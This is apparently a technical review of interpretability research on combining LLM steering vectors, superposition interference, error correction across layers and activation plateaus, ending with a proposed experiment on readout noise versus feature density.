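Moving the probe away from the typos also helped. David and colleagues added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and retrained the single-token probe to read from the end of that text. The loss from typos fell from 12 points to 0.6, and detection on prompts without typos rose from 97.4% to 99.3%, so the longer context made the readout more accurate in this case.

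## Steering with several vectors at once

Adding several steering vectors to a model usually works less well than adding one. In many experiments where researchers found this, the combined vectors push the activation too far or represent traits with related meanings. Superposition also seems to predict a loss, because each vector overlaps slightly with the directions of other features, but overlaps of the predicted size are too small to explain most of the reported losses.

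### What the additive model predicts

Adding n steering vectors of strength (length) α in random directions to an activation changes an unrelated readout by about α√(n/d), by the same reasoning as for the k/d law. In 4,096 dimensions, one vector ten times as strong as an ordinary active feature changes a typical unrelated readout by 0.16, and four such vectors change it by 0.31.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) gives a more general formula. If Δ is the total change to the activation, the average squared change in the other features' readouts is ΔᵀΣΔ, where Σ is the average of f fᵀ over those features' directions f. If the directions are spread evenly over the space, this reduces to |Δ|²/d. Then only the length of Δ matters, so one vector of strength 2α disturbs unrelated readouts as much as four perpendicular vectors of strength α each.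 In real models features cluster, and a change towards a cluster disturbs more of them.

A version of this measure closely tracked the damage from steering in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues got this result by varying the strength and method of steering, so anything else that grows with strength would also correlate with accuracy. They steered towards only one target direction at a time, which shows that a model can lose a lot of accuracy without any increase in the number of vectors.

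A vector's effect on its own readout should hardly depend on the others. It raises that readout by α, and the other n − 1 vectors together add or subtract about α√((n − 1)/d). With four vectors in 4,096 dimensions, their contribution is 2.7% of α, and reaching 10% would take about 40 other vectors.

Normalisation changes this prediction. If the activation has length L and the vectors are perpendicular to it and to each other, adding n of them increases its length to √(L² + nα²). Rescaling to a standard length then shrinks every readout. If α is half of L, one vector lengthens the activation by 12% and four lengthen it by 41%, so after rescaling, each of the four has 79% of the effect it would have had alone.

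Real steering vectors often overlap far more than random ones. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured vectors for five conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B, where random directions would have cosines of about 0.02. The cosine was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If the vectors in each pair have equal length, adding the first pair gives each tone only 55% of the intended push, and adding the second pair gives each tone 146%. These overlaps probably reflect related meanings. For example, experts tend to give long answers.

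Unequal lengths cause a different problem, because the longer vector can dominate the sum even when the vectors don't overlap. In a set of vectors for personality traits, Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest at the same layer. If two vectors that differ by this factor are perpendicular, their sum has a cosine of 0.94 with the longer one and 0.34 with the shorter.

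### Combining up to four writing styles

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 vectors for writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each vector is the difference between the average activations on responses with and without the style. For each vector, they searched for the layer and strength that expressed the style most strongly while keeping the average coherence score at 75 or more out of 100. Language models did the scoring.

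They then combined vectors in four ways:

- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own layer and full strength.
- **Orthogonalised:** remove from the second vector the part that points along the first, then add both.
- **Tuned mean:** average the two vectors after multiplying each by its own strength, so each gets half its usual dose.
- **Unit norm:** scale all vectors to the same length, average them, and multiply by one shared strength.

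The second and third methods differ from the first only if both vectors work best at the same layer. The table gives the results for two vectors. Used alone, the same vectors had average style scores of about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

| Method | Qwen: style | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
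| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

The losses range from a fifth to a half of the original style score. Adding a second vector with a random overlap would change the first vector's readout by less than 2%, so superposition between the two vectors cannot be the main cause.

The total steering strength probably matters much more. The search for single-vector strengths favoured the strongest effect that kept the text coherent, which left little room to add a second vector. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length makes the combined vector 41% longer. The full-strength methods therefore unsurprisingly produced incoherent text, which may also score badly on style.

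The other two methods apply each vector less strongly. For the unit-norm method, Subbiah and colleagues set the shared strength to twice the average length of a steering vector, regardless of how many vectors they combined. With two vectors, each is applied at roughly its original length. With four, each is applied at half that length, which is the weakest setting they considered for a single vector. The total push also shrinks, in proportion to 1/√n if the n vectors are perpendicular.

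This helps to explain the results with more vectors. Subbiah and colleagues tested up to four at once on realistic writing tasks, such as summarising a news story step by step, with similes and ampersands, in the style of a children's book. Style expression fell for every method as they added vectors. With four, most methods scored zero or less on a scale from −2 to 2. Coherence fell below 75 for the methods that use individually tuned strengths, but rose for the unit-norm method. They suggest that the shared strength needs to increase with the number of vectors. We therefore can't tell from their results how much style expression would have fallen at a constant dose per vector.

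*SYNC* (2026) describes the same trade-off in other work on personas: summing vectors moves the activation a long way, which limits how many one can safely combine, whereas averaging avoids large shifts.

Some of the loss would occur without any steering vectors. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, asked Qwen3-8B to satisfy several requirements at once, such as answering in Spanish and in 10 to 50 words. With written instructions, on one set of combinations, it met both requirements 90.7% of the time when given two and all three 83.7% of the time when given three. If each requirement had the same independent chance of success, the first figure would predict 86.4% for three requirements, so most of the decline comes from having one more requirement to meet. With added activation vectors, the success rates were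 only 1.6% and 0.6%, but the model produced broken text even with two requirements, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of adding a third.

### Three overlapping vectors at twelve layers

Deng (2026), in *GEMS*, studied a more extreme failure. Three vectors were meant to make a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, write with more empathy, more accountability and fewer words. Deng added all three at each of 12 consecutive layers. The activation grew to as much as 3.4 times its normal length, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 15 to more than 120,000.

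Deng attributes the collapse to two independent causes, excessive length and overlap. The vectors had pairwise cosines between 0.74 and 0.87. When Deng added one vector alone, the last-layer activation had a cosine of about 0.65 with that vector. With all three added, the cosines fell to about 0.4. Deng proposes that the part the vectors share builds up and suppresses what is distinctive about each.

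Simple geometry predicts the opposite change. The sum of three unit vectors with pairwise cosine c has a dot product of 1 + 2c with each of them and a length of √(3 + 6c). Its cosine with each is therefore √((1 + 2c)/3), which is 0.58 for perpendicular vectors and 0.93 for c = 0.8. Overlap makes the sum more similar to each vector because the component they share adds up.

The explanation still fails when the rest of the activation is included. Suppose the unsteered activation is perpendicular to all three vectors, and one vector at full strength gives a cosine of 0.65. Three vectors at full strength should then give 0.86. If the same total strength is split among the three, they should give 0.58. Both values are well above 0.4.

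Later layers are a more likely cause. The last layer is eleven layers after the final injection, and by then the model was no longer making sensible predictions. The vectors' directions may also overlap less at the last layer than at layers 10 to 19, where Deng measured them, which would lower the expected cosines.

Overlap did make the three vectors harder to tell apart. With a pairwise cosine of 0.8, each vector consists of a part common to all three and a distinctive part that accounts for 20% of its squared length. When the vectors are added, only the common parts reinforce one another, so the distinctive share of the squared length falls to 8%. Deng's measurements fit this. Two layers after the last injection, the activation had changed mainly along the first of three perpendicular axes, by 1.31, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 along the others. When Deng made the vectors perpendicular before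 adding them, the changes were 0.72, 0.41 and 0.30, much closer to the intended proportions.

The large overlap may come more from how Deng constructed the vectors than from how the model stores features. Each of the three vectors is the activation on a statement about a trait minus the activation on the same base prompt. Subtracting one activation from three others gives vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5 even if all four activations are perpendicular and equally long. The three statements also share an abstract, emphatic style.

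GEMS is a method for preventing the collapse. It makes the vectors perpendicular and modifies only the output of each layer's attention step, preserving that output's length, before the model adds it to the main activation. Deng tested GEMS on 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using the same three vectors.

| Steering | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 46 (92%) |
| Three vectors, all constraints | 49 (98%) |
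| Same, without making the vectors perpendicular | 46 (92%) |
| Same as all constraints, but applied to the layer's full output | 2 (4%) |
| Three vectors, no constraints | 2 (4%) |

Overlap between the vectors explains little of the difference between 98% and 4%. Without the step that makes the vectors perpendicular, the model solved as many problems as it did without steering. The difference of three problems could easily be chance. On ordinary text, leaving out this step raised perplexity from 15.15 to 15.49, compared with 25,173 for unconstrained addition.

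Preserving the length was not enough either, because the version applied to the full output did that and still failed. Deng concludes that this version corrupts the part of the layer that stores facts. A simpler possibility is that it steers much more strongly. The strengths in GEMS are fractions of the length of the vector being modified. A layer's full output includes everything earlier layers added, so it is usually much longer than a single attention output, and the same fractions produce a much larger change at each of the 12 layers.

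Because accuracy on mathematics problems doesn't show whether the steering worked, Deng also checked whether each vector, with all three active, still raised the probability of the words it favoured when used alone. This happened on 70% to 88% of prompts in five of six tests and on 58% in the sixth, compared with an average of 48% for random vectors. Three vectors can evidently act at once if the steering strength is moderate. But the accuracy figures come from one small model and 50 problems, and Deng never combined more than three vectors.

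### Perpendicular vectors that still interact

If linear overlap were the main problem, making the vectors perpendicular should solve it. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tried this with the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered one trait at a time, up and then down, and had a language model rate all five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the absolute difference between the ratings under upward and downward steering, averaged over the five steered traits.

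| Model | Vectors | Change in the steered trait | Change in the most affected other trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | perpendicular | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-8B | original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Mistral-8B | perpendicular | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Steering one trait changed some other trait about as much, and making the vectors perpendicular hardly reduced this side effect. Choosing the most affected of four traits exaggerates its size somewhat. Only one vector was active at a time, so combining vectors did not cause it. The result shows that perpendicular vectors can still affect the same trait.

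One reason is that the method replaces the original vectors with the closest perpendicular set. These new vectors are perpendicular to one another, but not to the other traits' original directions. If two original vectors have a cosine of 0.5, each new vector has a cosine of 0.26 with the other trait's original vector, so it can still change a linear readout of that trait.

The traits' related meanings are probably a larger factor. For example, steering Llama towards openness lowered neuroticism, and a judge may well rate the author of a curious, adventurous answer as calm. Removing the shared part of the vectors can also remove something useful. With perpendicular vectors, the fluency of text steered towards openness fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 out of 5. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that strict orthogonality made steering substantially less effective.

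Side effects can be smaller. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness changed carelessness 18% as much as it changed nervousness. The two vectors were not quite perpendicular, and the traits were positively correlated.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about combining vectors, because its experiments steered two traits at once and varied both strengths. The experiments tested Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as seeking wealth. The paper defines sensitivity as the standard deviation of one trait's score as the strength of the other trait's vector changes. The table gives the sensitivity of wealth-seeking to four other traits.

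| Second trait | Cosine with wealth-seeking | Sensitivity, ordinary addition | Sensitivity, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Myopia (preferring short-term rewards) | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Under ordinary addition, the sensitivity falls by only about a quarter while the cosine falls from 0.73 to almost zero. The myopia vector is nearly as perpendicular to the wealth vector as a random direction, yet it still affects wealth-seeking answers considerably, which linear overlap can't explain. The four vectors may differ in length and in how strongly they affect the model, so this is not a controlled test of overlap, but it suggests that much of the interaction arises after the injection layer.

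The new method describes each activation by one coordinate per trait and sets those coordinates to chosen values, instead of pushing every activation by the same amount. It reduced the sensitivity to myopia by 61% and the sensitivity to power-seeking by 46%. The improvement was greater for the myopia pair, which had almost no overlap to remove, so most of it must come from setting values rather than pushing. Setting the values without orthogonalising the vectors gave nearly the same result for both pairs. For strongly overlapping pairs, orthogonalising helped mainly by making the order of steering irrelevant. Ogasawara and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not eliminate interference.

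Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, argue that a steering vector can interfere with others added at later layers. The first vector changes the activations, so the later ones are applied to activations unlike those they were derived from. The researchers therefore trained each new vector partly on activations that the earlier ones had already shifted. In Llama-3-8B, this gave stronger personality scores for the same loss in text quality. A constant shift alone would not change which direction best separates two groups of activations, so this explanation requires the layers between the injections to respond nonlinearly.

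Interference also depends on which traits are combined. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) distinguishes traits that a model already shows by default from those that steering can bring out. In tests of pairs, destructive interference occurred only when both traits were ones that steering can bring out. A rule based only on the number of vectors would not predict this.

Steering vectors for unrelated traits can combine well. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered four models towards another language and towards shorter answers, adding each vector at the layer where it worked best. Both effects survived simple addition, but became less reliable at later layers, where the vectors overlapped more. The standard of success was not always high, as one successful example is short and in German but includes the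 ungrammatical phrase "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit".

### Why an injected vector is not just another active feature

The largest failures, such as the 4% in mathematics, come from pushing the activation too far. Side effects that persist between perpendicular vectors can come from related meanings and later nonlinear layers. Superposition may still contribute to the loss of coherence, because a large push slightly changes thousands of unrelated readouts and later layers may act on those changes.

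That contribution is hard to isolate, because the predicted disturbance depends on the length of the combined steering vector, and so does every other effect of steering too strongly. Comparing four equally strong perpendicular vectors with one vector twice as strong would at least show whether the number of vectors matters when the total length is the same. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) uses a related control for single vectors, comparing ordinary addition with a version that then restores the activation's original length.

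Researchers normally add the same steering vectors to every input. At the layer where they add them, the vectors act like features that are active on every input. They shift each readout by a constant offset without adding spread, so S stays exactly the same. Even a clear effect of the number of vectors would therefore not be an effect of feature density. The α√(n/d) formula describes how much the offsets vary across unrelated readouts, not the noise in any one readout.

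The strengths are also very different. Four perpendicular vectors of strength 10 add as much squared length as 400 features of strength 1, but they concentrate it in four directions, where the activation may reach values that never occurred in training. How later layers respond to such values can be poor evidence of how they handle 400 ordinary features.

To test how density affects steering, an experiment must instead keep the vector and its strength fixed and vary the number of features already active in the prompt. Before normalisation, the additive model predicts that the vector will shift its own readout by α at any density. The ratio of that shift to the noise should fall as more features become active, since the k/d law gives it as α√(d/k). A shift that is 20 times the noise with 25 active features would be only 5 times the noise with 400.

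## Error correction between layers

The k/d law describes a readout from a single activation, but a language model has dozens of layers, each computing with readings that already contain interference. If every layer enlarged the errors it received, they would soon obscure the features. A network that computes with overlapping features therefore needs some way to remove noise between layers. If language models do this, noise could grow with density in one layer and stay flat in another.

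### Why errors build up, and how thresholds remove them

A network computes in superposition if it computes more functions of its inputs than it has neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed networks that do this for logical operations. Suppose a layer must compute, for every pair of features, whether both are active. Their design needs far fewer neurons than the obvious one, which has one neuron per pair. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. To determine whether the features for French and food are both active, the next layer averages all the neurons that receive both. Other active features usually trigger only a few of these neurons, so the average is nearly right.

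Small errors in a layer's output are a problem when another layer uses that output, because they can grow exponentially with depth. An error of 0.01 that doubled at each layer would exceed 1 after seven layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with a correction layer, which outputs the same features with less interference. With correction layers, a network of width d can carry out long computations on up to about d^1.5 features (ignoring logarithmic factors) and give correct results on nearly all sparse inputs.

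Correction is possible because the features in this theory are either on or off. Two ReLU neurons can turn a noisy reading x into

2 ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.75),

which is 0 for every reading below 0.25 and 1 for every reading above 0.75. A reading of 0.1 becomes 0 and a reading of 0.9 becomes 1, so small errors disappear instead of reaching the next layer. (Two neurons per feature would be too many for a million features, so the correction layers also have to share neurons among features.) Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, describe a construction that eliminates the error completely, which allows a network of any depth.

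A threshold can't correct a reading that noise has pushed to the wrong side of it. The table shows the results of the formula above for readings in 4,096 dimensions, with normally distributed interference from k features of strength 1.

| Active features (k) | Spread before correction | Spread after correction | Error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.002 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.07% |
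| 400 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 5.5% |

Correction removes almost all of the noise with 25 active features, but only 40% with 400. It doesn't change the error rate in any row, because a reading above 0.5 stays above 0.5. An experimenter who measured only the spread after correction would see almost no spread when few features are active and a steep rise as more become active, but could not tell how many readings were on the wrong side of 0.5.

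### Plateaus around real activations

If a model removes small errors, a small change to an early activation should hardly affect later layers. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested this on GPT-2 small with ten-token texts. They rotated the last token's activation in random directions while keeping its length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. This stable region, called an activation plateau, did not appear around artificial activations drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

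Training seems to produce the plateaus. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* that the stable regions emerge during training and are more sharply defined in larger models and after more training.

Thresholds would explain why random changes have so little effect. An activation with 100 active features of strength 1 has a length of about 10. In 4,096 dimensions, a push of length 5 in a random direction changes a typical readout by only 0.08, which a threshold can remove. The same push along one feature's direction changes that feature's readout by 5, so a much smaller push should be enough to end the plateau in a feature direction. Heimersheim and Mendel found that a smaller turn ended the plateau when it was towards another real activation than when it was in a random direction. But Heimersheim later expressed less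 confidence in this result, because the choice of baseline may explain much of the difference.

The plateaus themselves are only weak evidence of error correction, as Hänni and colleagues acknowledge. Any accurate model should give similar outputs for similar inputs, whether or not its features overlap.

### One feature direction or a mixture of two

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the more specific hypothesis that each feature has its own threshold. If so, a push along one feature's direction should break the plateau sooner than an equally large push split between two features.

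Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-9B and prompts of only five tokens. They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2, again keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer, layer 40. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that causes this movement to exceed a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest movement that the less effective direction could produce. All measurements are medians over 30 prompts.

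For each pair, they measured this angle for many mixtures of the two directions and fitted the curve

(x/x₀)^p + (y/y₀)^p = 1.

Here x and y are the sizes of the push along the two directions when the plateau breaks, and x₀ and y₀ are the sizes needed to break it when each direction is used alone. Dividing by x₀ and y₀ keeps differences in sensitivity between the two directions from affecting the exponent p.

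If p is 2, the curve is an ellipse, and the model does not treat either direction as special compared with their mixtures. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions then breaks the plateau at the same total size as either direction alone. In general, the mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. This factor approaches 1.41 when p is very large, because the plateau then breaks only when the push along one direction reaches that direction's own threshold.

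They tested three ways of finding candidate feature directions:

- **Contrastive:** the average difference between the activations of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". There were 33 of these, for 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages.
- **SAE:** the 33 most active directions of a sparse autoencoder.
- **MELBO:** directions found by an automatic search for the largest change in a later layer.

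The controls were random directions, the main directions of variation in ordinary activations (PCA), and average differences between randomly paired activations. The last column of the table is calculated from the mean exponent.

| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Median | Extra size needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4% |
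| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The contrastive and SAE directions clearly differ from the controls. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker, since their interval nearly reaches 2 and overlaps those of all three controls. The effect is modest in every case. Dividing a push between two contrastive directions makes the model only about 6% more tolerant of it, compared with the 41% that fully independent thresholds would give.

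The result for contrastive directions held in five other models (Aya-Expanse-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen3-1.7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3), and with perturbations at layers 5, 10 and 20 of Gemma. It also held with different thresholds, measures of downstream change and sources of prompts. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all these variations. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

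They also checked the method on a small network designed to correct errors. It has 1,024 neurons and 4,096 to 16,384 features, and its activation function, tanh³, turns an input of 0.1 into 0.001 but an input of 2 into 0.9. The exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true feature directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them. The values for language models could therefore be low because the candidate directions are imperfect estimates of the model's features. The check shows that the method can detect error correction, but it doesn't rule out other causes of an exponent above 2.

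### What else could raise the exponent

Error correction fits an exponent above 2. A network that corrects errors must respond to a change concentrated in one feature and suppress an equally large change scattered over many, so it must be more sensitive along feature directions than along the directions between them. With an exponent of 2, the response is a quadratic function of the perturbation. A quadratic function in d dimensions has at most d independent sensitivities, so it can't make a million feature directions in 4,096 dimensions more sensitive than the directions between them.

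The experiments are better evidence for direction-specific thresholds than for superposition. Separate thresholds would also raise the exponent in a network with fewer features than dimensions, where features don't need to overlap. The experiments compared a few dozen directions of each kind, far fewer than the model has dimensions, so they can't show that the model has more favoured directions than dimensions.

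Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss another possibility, that real activations lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space. If an activation leaves the surface, later layers might push it back. This would produce plateaus even if the model had no fixed direction for each feature.

Even a linear response can give an exponent above 2 for some pairs. If the downstream effects of two directions partly cancel, with a cosine of −0.11, an even mixture must be 6% larger to have the same effect, just as with an exponent of 2.42. Effects that reinforce each other lower the exponent, but by less than equal cancellation raises it. For example, cosines of −0.2 and +0.2 correspond to exponents of about 2.95 and 1.58, which average 2.27. If both cases were equally common, the mean would therefore exceed 2, but the median would stay near 2. Since the medians for the candidate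 directions are 2.16 to 2.30, cancellation is probably not the main cause. The published measurements mix each pair with only one combination of signs. Repeating them with one direction of each pair reversed would show whether it is, because cancellation would become reinforcement.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that an exponent above 2 seems necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions that maximise the exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

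### Compressed computation

Indirect signs of computation in superposition have misled researchers before. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues presented the compressed computation model, a small network that seemed to use 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, few of which were active at once. A network that computes 50 of the outputs perfectly and ignores the others has an average loss of 0.083 per feature. The model's loss was lower, apparently because it shared neurons among features.

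Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a different part of the design. The model stored its inputs along 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions and added the neurons' output to this copy. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so a little of every input leaked into the outputs for the others. The neurons therefore had to compensate for the leakage as well as compute the ReLUs, so their target was in effect ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

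When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the model no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. When they replaced M with a random matrix, the advantage returned and, up to a point, grew with the size of the matrix. A network first trained with M lost its advantage immediately when they continued training without it, so the low loss came from the extra term itself rather than from a better way of computing the ReLUs that M had helped the network find.

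They also tested each trained network on inputs of different densities, which the toy studies of stored features had not done. Networks trained on sparse inputs had a higher loss per feature on denser ones. This is the direction expected from interference, but the loss includes errors on the term Mx, so it doesn't isolate the noise in the readouts.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, later trained a network that appears to compute in superposition. They removed the stored copy of the inputs, and with it M, and minimised the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power penalises large errors much more, so ignoring half of the features greatly increases the loss. The trained network computed all 100 features about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network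 that computes only 50. With squared error, the same network still learned just half of the features.

In the successful network, each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these combinations. Each feature also has slightly negative weights to all the other neurons, whose ReLUs then output zero. The network's outputs are about 19% too small, which limits how much an active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones.

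Borobia and colleagues found the same dependence on the training objective in 400 small networks. Even the best linear readout had 19 to 32 times the minimum possible interference in networks trained on squared error, but only 1.0002 times in networks trained on the fourth power of the error. Both studies used small networks and artificial tasks. The 50-neuron network has only one hidden layer, so it cannot show whether training produces error correction between layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave that question open for deeper networks.

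### Why a density test has to compare layers

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, took pairs of texts that differ only in the last token and moved GPT-2 Large's activation step by step from one to the other. For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first text for most of the path, forming a plateau, and then switched abruptly to that of the second. The plateaus were flatter and the switch sharper when more layers separated the change from the measurement. Early layers contributed somewhat more to this effect than late ones.

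The effect depended on the MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The plateaus vanished when Shinkle and Heimersheim held the outputs of these blocks constant, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. If the plateaus do reflect error correction, it is spread over many layers and happens mainly in the MLP blocks.

The noise in a readout could then depend on density in one layer and not in another. Suppose an early layer writes "French" into the activation, and later MLP blocks remove the interference from its readout. At the early layer, S should fall as 1/√k. At the later layer, the spread might be close to zero with 25 or 100 active features and become noticeable only with several hundred, as in the table of corrected readings. A probe on the later layer alone could miss an effect that is visible earlier. In a transformer, each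 block's output is added to the existing activation, so the old interference stays unless a block writes something that cancels it.

Error correction can't stop readout noise from growing with the number of active features for every feature at once. All m readouts at a layer are computed from the same d numbers, so the table of how strongly each readout depends on each feature has rank at most d, however nonlinear the earlier layers were. The lower bound on interference that Borobia and colleagues use applies to any such table. If the features are independent and far outnumber the dimensions, the noise variance averaged over all features is therefore at least about k/d at every layer. In 4,096 dimensions, a model could keep the readouts of a few thousand features (perhaps those that the next layer uses) nearly free of interference, but it couldn't do so for a million.

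A test should measure the same features on the same inputs at several layers, including the one where each feature first becomes readable. It should cover more than a few prominent concepts, since the model may remove the most noise from those. If noise rises steeply with the number of active features (k) in early layers and less steeply in later ones, that would suggest correction, provided that the later layers still have as many active features. If k is lower there, noise should fall even without correction.

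None of these studies measured plateaus at different feature densities. The language-model experiments used short prompts and did not sort them by the number of active features. The toy network with built-in correction always had two active features, and only the ratio of features to neurons varied.

Such a measurement would need a scale other than the angle at which the plateau breaks. An activation's length grows as √k, so turning it by 10° moves it a distance of 0.9 with 25 active features of strength 1 and 3.5 with 400. The plateau could look narrower in the denser activation merely because the same angle is a larger push.

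Making activations denser artificially is also risky. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from autoencoder directions lack the plateaus that surround real ones. Adding such directions to raise the density might therefore stop the model's error correction from working for reasons unrelated to the number of active features.

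## A controlled test of readout noise against feature density

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues asked whether there is a statistical test for superposition and whether anyone can estimate how sparse a real model's features are. Both questions are still open. In a review of such questions four years later, Shi and colleagues argue that a test for superposition has no definite result until someone specifies the features, the type of decoder and the accuracy required. A density test is more modest. It measures how the noise in a linear readout of a few named features changes with feature density.

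No published study seems to vary the number of active features while testing probes in a language model, although a short search of preprints could easily have missed one. The closest work is Vompa's simulations, which used only artificial features. The experiment below is therefore a proposal, based on the methods and problems of the studies discussed so far, and its predicted results are calculated. It begins with artificial activations, whose features are known, and then moves to a language model.

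### Calibration on artificial activations

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a generator of artificial activations for testing SAEs. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per sample, and it records which ones are active. Each activation is constructed as a sum of feature directions, so a method that can't detect interference here would have little chance of detecting it in a language model.

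For the calibration, researchers would keep all 16,384 directions and vary only how often the features are active. If the features are independent and equally strong, the k/d law predicts the following.

| Active features, on average | Separation (S) | Error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6.72 | 0.04% | 1.000 |
| 34 | 4.75 | 0.9% | 0.9996 |
| 68 | 3.36 | 4.6% | 0.991 |
| 136 | 2.38 | 12% | 0.95 |

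Doubling the density from 34 to 68 should therefore lower the separation from about 4.75 to 3.36. Counting errors is an inefficient way to check this. Vompa used only settings with at least 100 failures, because the relative error of a count is about one over its square root, or 10% for a count of 100. With 34 active features, collecting 100 errors takes about 11,500 samples, while estimating the noise variance to within 10% takes only about 200.

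The first run should use the simplest version of the data, in which every feature is active on 0.2% of samples, all have the same strength, and none are related. The standard version is more realistic but harder to interpret. Doubling the rate of its most common feature from 40% of samples to 80% would reduce the variance that feature contributes, from 0.24 to 0.16 times its squared strength, because a feature that is nearly always active behaves like a constant. The standard version also arranges 10,880 of the features in trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and two siblings can't be active together, so doubling the programmed rates may not double the number of active features. Researchers can restore these complications one at a time once the simple version gives the right numbers.

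The tested feature's frequency should stay the same throughout. If that feature also became more common, a larger share of the probe's detections would be correct, and the probe could look better for this reason alone.

Feature strengths in the standard version also vary from sample to sample. At every density, this variation spreads out the readings for samples that contain the feature, so samples without it give a cleaner measure of interference.

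One existing result roughly agrees with the law. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features and reported an average AUROC of 0.9999. For normally distributed readings, that corresponds to a separation of about 5.3. This is slightly better than the predicted 4.75, as expected for trained probes, which can partly cancel the most common features. But they tested the probes at only one density. When they varied the firing rates, they only lowered them, and they scored SAEs instead of probes.

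The calibration also needs a case without interference. With 700 perpendicular features in 768 dimensions, the noise in a good probe should be close to zero at every density. If the measured noise still grows, something is wrong with the method.

The benchmark's features overlap with their closest neighbours by about 0.15 on average, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is similar to what a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. But the noise depends on the typical overlap between features, which is smaller in a wider model. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, three times as many as the benchmark, so 102 active features in Gemma-2-2B would give the same separation as 34 in the benchmark.

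### Prompts that change one thing at a time

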